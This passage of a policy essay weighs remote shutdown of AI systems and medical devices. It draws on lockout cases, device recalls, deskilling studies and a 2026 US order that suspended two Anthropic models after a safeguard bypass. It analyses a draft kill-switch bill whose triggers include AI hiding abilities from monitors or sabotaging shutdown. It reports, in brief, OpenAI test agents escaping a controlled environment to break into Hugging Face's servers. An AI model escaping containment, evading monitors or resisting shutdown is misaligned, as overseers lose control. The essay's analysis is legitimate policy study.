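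This is close to what Zittrain had proposed for stolen tanks. It worked well for Ukraine partly because Ukraine decided which terminals belonged on the list and SpaceX enforced it. A hospital would be in a similar position if its AI developer could cut off stolen accounts but had to use the hospital's register to decide which accounts were genuine.

The arrangement lasts only as long as SpaceX agrees to it. A year earlier, Reuters had reported that American negotiators pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off its access to Starlink. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, denied the report. Ukraine had no equally good substitute, so it had reason to take even an unconfirmed threat seriously.

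### Intruders with valid passwords

Texas Auto Center, a car dealer in Austin, fitted its customers' cars with a small box that let it disable the ignition or sound the horn if a customer fell behind on payments. In February 2010, more than 100 customers found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horn was blaring. Some missed work or paid for a tow truck. A recently dismissed employee, whose own account the dealer had closed, had got in with a colleague's password. The trouble lasted about five days, until the dealer changed everyone's passwords. Police traced the intruder through the internet address used to log in.

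The system had a sensible safeguard: it couldn't stop a car that was already running, so every car was in a safe state when the intruder disabled it. But it didn't limit how many cars could be disabled. A dealer with about a thousand customers might need to disable a few cars on an ordinary day. If disabling more than five a day had required a second person's approval, the intruder could have disabled at most 25 cars in five days.

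In March 2026, attackers used the same method on a much larger scale against Stryker, an American company that makes surgical implants, hospital beds and defibrillators. Stryker managed its staff's computers and phones with Microsoft's Intune, which lets administrators remotely erase lost devices. The attackers gained administrator access and ordered Intune to erase tens of thousands of devices. A group linked to Iran claimed responsibility. The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping, although the company said its medical products remained safe to use.

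In both attacks, the control system worked as designed and carried out an order from an authorised account. Signed orders wouldn't have helped if the intruder's account could sign them. Requiring two administrators to approve any mass erasure would have helped, provided the intruder controlled only one account.

That kind of limit could hinder an emergency stop, which may have to reach every hospital within minutes. A developer could avoid the conflict with two separate tools. The accounts department's tool would suspend one customer at a time, after notice, with a low daily limit. The emergency tool would reach everyone, but only a few people could use it, with keys they kept off the company's ordinary network. The emergency tool also shouldn't be able to delete anything. A developer can reverse a mistaken stop in minutes if the program and its records are intact, while Stryker had to rebuild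 the devices the attackers erased.

### How common is this?

| Case | Who used the switch | What they wanted | Who was harmed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon, 1990 | Logisticon | Payment | Revlon and its warehouse workers | Software restored after three days; lawsuit |
| Texas cars, 2010 | Dismissed employee | Apparently revenge | Over 100 drivers | New passwords after about five days; arrest |
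| Full Circle, 2014 | CompuGroup | $20,000 | The clinic and its 3,500 patients | Paper charts; federal investigation |
| Impuls trains, 2022 | Disputed; Newag denies it | Apparently repair work | Railways, passengers and a rival workshop | Researchers unlocked most trains; court cases |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | Deye | Control over where its products are sold | Owners who had paid | Return to the supplier |
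| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft | Probably to comply with EU sanctions | A refiner's staff | Lawsuit; service restored in about a week |
| Starlink, 2026 | SpaceX, with Ukraine | To cut off Russian forces | Russian forces; some unregistered Ukrainians | Registration |
| Stryker, March 2026 | Attackers linked to Iran | Apparently retaliation | Stryker and its customers | Rebuilding the devices |

These cases prove that holders and intruders do use the switch for their own ends, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Most became public because somebody sued or because many people lost a service on the same day. When a threat works, the customer pays and the system keeps running, so there is no lawsuit or outage to make it public. The real proportions are unknown, but as an invented example, if nine in ten customers gave in when a supplier threatened to cut them off, and the public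 heard about half of the lockouts that followed when customers refused, there would be 20 threats for every known lockout.

The list also leaves out every supplier that put up with an unpaid bill. Gallagher said Logisticon had never been in such a dispute before, and most software companies have presumably never locked anyone out. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many suppliers could have used a switch, as well as how many did.

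None of the cases in the table involves a developer that stopped a hospital's AI system to gain leverage. This is only mildly reassuring, because one developer's decision could affect many hospitals at once. Suppose 500 hospitals have used AI to draw up medicine lists for two years, and no developer has locked any of them out. If each hospital's risk were independent, 1,000 hospital-years without a lockout would suggest a rate below about three per 1,000 hospitals a year, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. But if five developers supply all 500 hospitals, and each would treat its customers alike, the record covers only ten developer-years. That is too few to rule out each developer cutting off its customers about once every three years.

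Deliberate lockouts are probably rarer than accidental outages for any one hospital, but they can last much longer. Full Circle's lockout had lasted about two months when Bangor Daily News reported it. A hospital locked out for two months once in 200 years would lose as many hours, on average, as one that had an outage like Amazon's every two years. Each hour of a lockout may also do more harm, since a supplier in a dispute can choose the moment when its customer is least able to manage without the system.

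Regulators could easily collect better figures by requiring suppliers to report each time they suspend service to a hospital or utility, or formally threaten to, and to give the reason. This would reveal the threats that worked as well as the ones that ended in court.

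## Patients and clinicians when a device or AI tool is withdrawn

Counting suspensions would show how often hospitals lose a system, but not how much this harms patients. The earlier calculations treated that harm as a single number, *S* for stopping a sound system or *c* for each hour without it. Hardly anyone has measured it for AI tools, but there is better evidence from implants, breathing machines and hospital computers, which makers have sometimes had to change or withdraw while patients were using them.

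### Updating pacemakers in the clinic

Security researchers found that someone near a patient could send unauthorised radio commands to certain Abbott pacemakers, draining the battery or changing how the device paced the heart. About 465,000 people in the US had one of these pacemakers. The FDA knew of no patient harmed this way, but in August 2017 it approved new software that would accept commands only from authorised equipment.

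Many patients had a bedside monitor that exchanged data with the pacemaker, but Abbott did not use it to deliver the update. According to the FDA notice reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, each patient had to visit a clinic, where the update took about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA also published failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier updates. The last column below shows how many failures those rates would produce among all 465,000 patients.

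| What could go wrong | Rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails partway and the old software reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its current settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The pacemaker loses diagnostic data | None reported | – |
| The pacemaker stops working altogether | 0.003% | About 14 |

The advice to doctors suggests why the update had to happen in person, which the notice doesn't explain. Patients who depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat were to have the update where staff could pace the heart temporarily and replace the device. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) links this advice to the risk of a malfunction. If a pacemaker stopped during an update, clinic staff could respond, but a patient asleep at home might die.

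The update caused fewer problems than patients might have feared from the FDA's figures. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports complications of any kind in 0.032% of more than 406,000 updates to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, or about 130 cases, mostly discomfort while the backup mode was on. But after two years, doctors had updated only about a quarter of the devices in use, while Abbott had patched nearly all the active bedside monitors remotely. Requiring a visit protected patients from a failed update but left most of them with the original flaw. That tradeoff was reasonable when nobody was exploiting the flaw, but the updates would have been far too slow during an attack.

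Abbott's equipment will not start an update while the patient's heart is beating fast, because an implanted defibrillator can't deliver a shock during the three minutes an update takes. Developers could take the same precaution when they design a remote shutdown. For example, a hospital's software could finish the medication list for a patient on the way to the operating theatre before it shut down, unless the developer had reason to think the list was wrong.

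### Backup modes that hurt patients

A woman in Virginia went to an emergency department after her implanted defibrillator had shocked her twice without warning. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) summarises a case report on her by Xiaoxiao Qian and colleagues. Her bedside monitor had the new software, but her implant still had the old version. The link between them had dropped and reconnected several times in a short period. The implant treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode.

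In that mode, the defibrillator shocked any heart rhythm faster than 146 beats a minute. The woman had atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that sometimes raised her heart rate above 150 but didn't require a shock. The doctors concluded this was the most likely cause. They restored her settings, installed the update and sent her home.

A setting that is safe for most patients was therefore unsafe for her, and an unreliable radio link was enough to trigger it. Almost three quarters of the affected defibrillators had the same mismatch between new monitor software and old implant software, although Qian and colleagues said theirs was the first reported case of a shock.

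Another manufacturer, Boston Scientific, had a more serious problem with its pacemakers' "Safety Mode", which was meant for critical failures. Battery trouble could make a pacemaker restart repeatedly and enter this mode permanently. It could then no longer regulate the heart properly, and surgeons had to replace it. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* links the problem to more than 800 injuries and two deaths. Designers have to check that a device's safe state is safe for the patients who will depend on it, including unusual ones.

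### Closing a channel and leaving the device on

Medtronic, another maker of heart implants, avoided stopping anything when it found a flaw in 2018. Clinicians adjust its implants with a bedside computer called a programmer, which could download software updates from Medtronic over the internet. In its *Security bulletins*, Medtronic acknowledges that an attacker might have exploited weaknesses in this process remotely and harmed a patient, though it had no reports of this happening. Davis reports in *Medical device vendor disables internet updates over hacking risk, FDA alerts* that the flaw affected 34,000 devices.

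On 11 October, Medtronic closed the download network. Medtronic (2018) told hospitals that its staff would install future updates by hand from a USB drive. The programmers didn't need the internet for ordinary use, so the FDA advised clinicians to keep using them. Medtronic later fixed the weaknesses and told customers they could reconnect.

Closing the programmer's online update service affected patients very little, because Medtronic had kept the programmer's functions separate from its updates and already had another way to deliver them. The closure was still slow, since HIPAA Journal notes that an advisory about the flaw had appeared in February. It could also have confused staff, because anyone who tried to download an update got an error about being unable to connect, just as they would with a broken cable.

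A developer who suspects that an intruder has got into its update system could close the update channel and let a hospital's medicine program keep running on the installed version. This would not fix the missing decimal points, since the installed version already has that fault, but it would keep out a forged update without taking away anyone's lists.

### Alerts that stopped without warning

Dexcom makes a sensor that people with diabetes wear to measure their blood sugar every few minutes. Its Follow service also sends the readings to parents and carers and alerts them when the level becomes dangerous (Mukherjee, 2019, *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout*). Late on 29 November 2019, the day after Thanksgiving, Follow failed. The sensors still worked and warned the people wearing them, but parents and carers in other rooms or other towns received no readings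 or alerts. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom didn't fully restore the service until the middle of the following week.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Dexcom took hours to alert diabetic patients their glucose monitors weren’t working* describes a ten-year-old boy whose blood sugar fell dangerously low as he slept on the night of the outage. His mother found out only because his brother heard him moaning and called for help. A grandparent quoted in ASweetLife's *The Dexcom Follow App Crash, and the Ensuing Outrage* blamed the outage for a grandson's hospital stay. These are families' own accounts, and no one has published a count of the people harmed.

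Families had other ways to monitor their children once they knew Follow was not working. Some parents woke every two hours to check on their child, as they had before Follow existed, and others put a baby monitor beside the bed to hear the sensor's own alarm. Some already ran Nightscout, an independent open-source service, alongside Dexcom's. But Dexcom took hours to announce the problem, and a parent who gets an alert only when something is wrong will take silence to mean that the child is fine. Families who had learned to manage diabetes before Follow could return to old habits, while those who had always relied on it had to work out a new routine that night.

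Dexcom's chief executive, Kevin Sayer, called the delay "unacceptable". MedTech Dive reports that he partly blamed features that Dexcom had not adapted properly when it moved to a new cloud provider, and that he promised in-app messages and a status page. Those measures tell users about an outage sooner, but the service still depends on outside servers. Follow went down again on 12 June 2025, according to Dexcom's *Cloudflare, GCP IAM outage* (2025).

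A warning that doesn't rely on the failed server is easy to build. The parent's phone can sound an alarm if no reading has arrived for, say, twenty minutes. A ward can print the time of the last successful update at the top of every medicine list, so that a nurse notices when the program has stopped updating the list.

Dexcom's user agreement tells customers to rely on the sensor itself if the online service is down. That advice is sound and limits the company's legal exposure, but it had little effect on how families behaved. Weston Nordgren, the father of a child with diabetes and an officer of the foundation behind Nightscout, said that many had come to rely mainly on something meant as a supplement. Hospitals may also come to depend on a tool they bought as an extra check, so an estimate of *S* has to start from how staff use the tool now.

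### Retinal implants without a maker

In the preceding cases, patients still had a company working on a fix. Second Sight, a Californian firm, made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor worn on the body, which passed signals to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people had received an Argus implant when the company ran into financial trouble. It stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to focus on a brain implant, then laid off most of its staff in March 2020.

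A 2022 IEEE Spectrum investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris found people still using Second Sight's Argus retinal implants, which nobody had switched off, and worrying that a part would break. When the processor of a Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, failed in late 2020, Second Sight couldn't repair it, and he had to look for spare parts elsewhere. Ross Doerr, an American user, needed a brain scan but couldn't get information from the company about the precautions doctors must take before giving an MRI to someone with an Argus. He had a different kind of scan instead.

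A ban on remote switches would not have helped either man, because the supplier was gone. They lacked spare processors and instructions that any hospital could follow. A company could deposit both with an independent body before it implants its first device, and set aside money to pay for them. For an AI tool, the equivalent would be a deposited copy of the software with everything another firm needs to run it. That works only if somebody has tried running the copy, and a clinic would still need people who understand the software.

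### A faulty machine or none

In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of ventilators and sleep-apnoea machines. Sleep apnoea makes people stop breathing repeatedly during the night, and the machines keep the airway open by blowing air through a mask. Philips had lined both types of device with foam to reduce noise. The foam could break down, and users might inhale particles or gases from it, with possible effects ranging from headaches to cancer.

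Philips advised people with sleep apnoea to stop using the machines and speak to their doctor, but told people on life-supporting ventilators not to stop until they had spoken to theirs. The difference makes sense, because a person who can't breathe unaided could die without the machine, while the cancer risk was long-term. Sleep apnoea also varies in severity. For someone with a mild case, a few months without treatment may mean little more than poor sleep, while a lorry driver with a severe case could fall asleep at the wheel.

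Philips needed well over a year to repair or replace most of the machines, and its competitors couldn't fill the gap because they were short of electronic components. Patients and doctors therefore had to compare two harms that neither could measure well. The FDA's advice allowed several options, including continuing to use the recalled machine if the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed the risk.

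Later evidence didn't settle whether patients should have stopped treatment. Philips reported tests suggesting that the foam was unlikely to cause appreciable harm in most users, but the FDA considered the testing inadequate. The FDA had also received hundreds of reports of deaths that people associated with the foam, though such reports don't show what caused a death. If the risk was as low as Philips came to believe, stopping treatment did some patients more harm than good.

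If Philips had been able to turn off every machine remotely in June 2021 and had done so, the driver with severe apnoea would have had no say. The recall let people with the same faulty machine make different decisions, and any single order to stop would have been wrong for some of them. This is a strong argument against a compulsory remote stop for a device that harms slowly and treats something serious. It is much weaker for the decimal-point fault, which can kill a patient the same day and which no ward has enough information to assess on its own.

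### Colonoscopy after AI

An AI tool can also change the people who would have to take over from it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at what happened to colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres after the centres introduced such software in late 2021.

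The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors continued to do many examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648) in the three months after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

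The study was observational. The days with AI were chosen at random, but the comparison between the months before and after AI was introduced was not randomised, and other things changed between those periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tiredness or haste could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

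Some of the study's own figures are also reasons for caution. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues list many of these weaknesses themselves and ask for randomised trials.

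Whether the doctors lost skill or changed habits makes little difference to a patient when the AI is off, but it matters a good deal for the remedy, because old habits may return within days once the software is permanently removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

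| | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the last figure was measured | On days without AI, while it was still in use | After AI was gone | After AI was gone |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after the software was withdrawn, but this doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without it, so a real effect might fade after the AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the software, and people are unlikely to come to rely on a tool that doesn't help them. A moderate effect also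 remains possible, since the study's confidence interval includes a fall in detection among the experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and also found no decline in unaided detection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes this result as reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors may also improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. None of these studies has repeated the Polish comparison with better controls, so the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is best treated as a warning that needs checking.

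A hospital planning for a shutdown would learn most from evidence on the first few days without the tool, but neither European study reports those days separately. The Polish doctors knew that the AI would soon be back, and the Norwegian figures are averages over months in which old habits had time to return.

If the Polish figures are right, they also change how to estimate the harm from switching AI off. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Without it, they would have found them in about 29 fewer patients per thousand, though that gap is small enough to be chance. Compared with the period before the centres had AI, the shortfall is 60 per thousand. A manager who assumes that staff will return to their old performance would expect no shortfall.

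### Deaths when hospitals lose their computers

The largest losses of hospital computing come from ransomware, in which attackers lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, examines attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It finds that the number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week of an attack.

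That drop makes deaths hard to compare, since ambulances may take the sickest new patients elsewhere. The three economists therefore looked at people already in the hospital when the attack began. About 4 in 100 of these patients died there during an attack, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The estimate is based on a fairly small number of attacks and leaves out younger patients and anyone who died after an ambulance had to drive further.

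An outage at one hospital also strains neighbouring hospitals. When ransomware hit a San Diego hospital group for about four weeks in 2021, Christian Dameff and colleagues found that ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by about 35% and the number of patients who left before seeing a doctor more than doubled.

Other evidence is less alarming. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted much of England's health service for about a week, and Saira Ghafur and colleagues found 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no rise in deaths. In 2020, a woman in Germany died after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital diverted her ambulance to another city. Prosecutors later decided they couldn't show the delay had caused her death, because she was already so ill, though many newspapers had called it the first death from ransomware.

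One extra death per hundred patients is far too high an estimate for the loss of most AI tools, because ransomware disrupts much more of a hospital's work. It can take away records, test results, scans and email at once, for weeks, and staff can't trust a computer until someone has cleaned it. A hospital that loses only its medicine program can still look up a patient's allergies and call the laboratory. For some AI tools the right figure may be close to zero, as it probably was when the Michigan hospital silenced its sepsis alerts.

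The June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for several London hospitals, is a closer comparison. The hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments even though their own computers kept working. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the factors that contributed to a patient's death. Disruption at one outside supplier had these effects because so many decisions on the wards depended on its results.

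A small risk at each hospital can add up to many deaths when every hospital loses the same tool. In an invented example, 500 hospitals each have 200 elderly inpatients. At the ransomware rate, each hospital would have two extra deaths. If losing the medicine program did only a twentieth as much harm, each would have an average of a tenth of an extra death, which no single hospital could detect in its own figures, but the 500 hospitals together would have 50. The total might be higher, because ambulances couldn't take patients to a nearby hospital that still had its lists.

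### What a tested fallback needs

Staff time is usually the first thing to run out. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and admits 80 more each day. If a pharmacist needs 6 minutes to check an existing medicine list by hand and 15 to write a new one, the first day without the program takes 40 hours of checking and 20 of writing. Five pharmacists on eight-hour shifts have only 40 hours in total, even if they drop everything else. If they write all the new lists but check existing ones only for the 30% of patients on the most dangerous drugs, the work falls to 32 hours, which they can just manage. The hospital also knows in advance which patients will have to wait.

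Those 6 and 15 minutes have to come from a drill in which staff on at least one ward actually work without the program, at night or at a weekend as well as on a quiet weekday. Tired people make mistakes when they write lists quickly, so a second pharmacist should check a sample of the lists against the notes. The program can keep running where the ward can't see it, so that someone can step in if the ward misses something dangerous.

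The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations unaided after the software arrived, but their detection rate still fell. If the AI was the cause, regular days without it were not enough to keep them in practice. Doctors and pharmacists probably also need to see their own results from those days, so that they can notice a decline and act on it.

The FDA told clinics to print or save a patient's pacemaker settings before an update in case the device lost them. A ward's printed medicine lists serve the same purpose, as long as staff also note any changes made since the last printout. The ward also needs to know whether the developer stopped the program because the lists were wrong. If so, many of the printed doses may be missing decimal points, and the pharmacists would have to rebuild the lists from the doctors' notes.

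Spare equipment takes the longest to arrange. Clinics updated pacemakers one patient at a time, so they could keep a temporary one ready, but Philips's customers all needed a new machine in the same year. No hospital can store a duplicate of everything, but several can share a reserve of ventilators, or of computers loaded with an older version of the software, as long as they don't expect to all need it on the same day. The reserve has to be larger if it is meant to cover a shutdown that affects every hospital in the region. Someone also has to switch on the machines occasionally to check that they still work.

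## Who may order a shutdown, and under what rules

How quickly a hospital has to switch to its fallback depends on who orders the shutdown and what the law requires them to do first. American law requires very little. When officials wanted two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, they used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology.

### The order of 12 June

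Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that caught risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the US or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic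 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for all users.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a short test of Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Washington time, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. If officials allowed only 90 minutes, as Axios reported, either that period began after the letter arrived or the cutoff reached some users after the deadline.

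The government has not published its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which makes a company apply for an export licence immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

Export law doesn't fit a hosted model well. The weights are the clearest example of exportable technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, and a customer abroad receives only answers. US rules had not traditionally treated foreign use of software on American servers as an export, which is why the House passed a bill in January to cover it. The government could argue that some answers, such as help with building a hacking tool, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would justify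 blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block them. The legal question therefore depended on how serious the flaw in the filters was.

Officials could also get companies to comply without the legal power to compel them. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing of new models and expressly avoided creating a licensing requirement. Later that month, according to Perez, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but under protest.

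### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gives the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks says that a company both sides trusted (reportedly Amazon) demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a reluctant last resort.

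Anthropic replied that it had seen the method find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It also warned that if every company had to withdraw models for flaws this narrow, nearly all new releases would stop.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, confirms that Amazon researchers found the method. It also discloses that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a fact the first statement left out. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

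But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried that the same trick would work for something worse. Anthropic says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong both before and after the fix. That counts against the worry, but it is again the company's summary of the testers' conclusions.

There was also reason to suspect a political motive. The Pentagon was still in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves that officials acted in bad faith, but a published standard for shutdowns would at least have let people check whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

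### The return in stages

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

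This was a sensible way to reopen a service. Anthropic fixed the fault, the government checked the fix, and a small group got access before the public did. But no law required any of these steps or set a date for them. A customer who lost Fable 5 on 12 June couldn't have known whether to plan for a weekend without it or several months.

### How much harm the withdrawal did

The episode is poor evidence about what happens to people who depend on a model, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and hardly anyone had had time to depend on it. A careful hospital would test a new model for much longer than that before using it for anything involving patients' medicines.

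Users also had an easy fallback. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message that Willison received recommended Opus 4.8. Most customers could return to whatever they had been using the week before. An order against Opus 4.8, after customers had built it into their daily work, would have disrupted that work much more.

The companies using Mythos 5 probably lost more. They were trying to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, and even the first to regain access went two weeks without the model. It is unclear whether any attacker benefited.

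For hospitals, how the shutdown happened matters more than the harm it did. The order arrived late on a Friday, when hospitals have few pharmacists on duty, and nothing required the officials to find out who relied on the models.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. These details come from the draft of 13 July, ten days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

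The draft applies to AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers a company that operates such a system or a product containing one, offers it to others as an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would have to review these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

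CyberScoop objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an AI system is, and that the bill gives CISA too much discretion. Under the revenue test, Anthropic would probably have qualified in June because of revenue from its older models. But a new company whose first model sold well from January could stay outside the law until the following January, however dangerous the model was.

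Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The draft makes no exception for copies on a customer's own closed network. CISA would therefore have to settle in its rules what the switch must be able to shut off, which Klaassen and Frazier found unclear.

A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The maximum emergency fine would be nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which might not be enough to make the company withdraw its best product.

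### Would the June facts have met its triggers?

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds of incident, which the table applies to Fable 5 and to the hospital program that drops decimal points.

| Trigger | Fable 5 in June 2026 | Missing decimal points |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one | Doubtful: Anthropic reportedly refused a request, not an order | No |
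| Unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage | No | Only once the harm is that large |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Nobody alleged this | No |
| Loss of control: the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Doubtful: people were directing it | Doubtful: the program has a fault, not a goal |

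On these facts the bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because it would let the Secretary issue a shutdown instruction only if a covered incident had already happened. An official could argue that Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model was interference with a shutdown instruction, but the instruction would have to be lawful.

This is awkward for the bill's supporters because Rep. Ted Lieu cited the White House's action against Anthropic and OpenAI as a reason for the bill, according to an article his office reproduced. Officials could still use the export rules instead.

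The triggers also come late for a hospital. Unless the Secretary stretched the definition of loss of control, the government could do nothing about the missing decimal points until ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. The developer could stop the program on its own initiative. This may be the right division of labour, because a federal department is unlikely to notice a dosing error before the company that receives the complaints, and a lower threshold would give officials more chances to order a wrongful stop.

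### The exemption for testing

CyberScoop objects that the bill's exemption for "red-teaming or other structured testing" might leave out the attack on Hugging Face, but the wording is unclear. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs by the time they broke into Hugging Face's servers. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI could answer that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define.

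Some exemption for testing is necessary, because developers deliberately try to get their models to hide things or resist shutdown, to find such behaviour before customers do. If every successful attempt counted as a covered incident, a developer would have to report it within 15 days and might receive a shutdown order as a result of its own testing. The exemption might also cover Amazon's work on Fable 5, which would be another reason the June events fall outside the bill.

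### A check that applies only when writing the rules

The draft requires CISA to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, but the clause on emergency orders has no such requirement. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which covers the danger of letting the system run but not the harm of stopping it. A Secretary could comply with that clause and still shut down a program that hundreds of hospitals were using.

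Rules made in advance set what a developer must be able to do, but they don't limit what the Secretary may order in an emergency, even if they take hospitals into account, as supporters could argue. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a more useful check because it applied to the shutdown itself. According to Perez, a developer carrying out a shutdown would have had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. Congress could add a similar requirement to the emergency clause. Supporters could object that nobody has time to survey hospitals in an emergency, so the requirement could include an exception for cases where even a few minutes' delay would be harmful.

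### An appeal that does not suspend the order

A company that received an order would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to keep the system off in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Filing a petition doesn't suspend the order, which makes sense because any developer could otherwise keep a dangerous system running for days just by filing one. The rule that the order stands if the Secretary misses the five-day deadline is harder to justify. Congress could reverse that rule so that the order lapses instead, which would give a busy department a reason to look at the evidence again.

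Only the company that received the order could petition. A hospital would know far more than the developer about how the shutdown was affecting its patients, but it would have to persuade the developer to pass that information on.

### Where the bill stands

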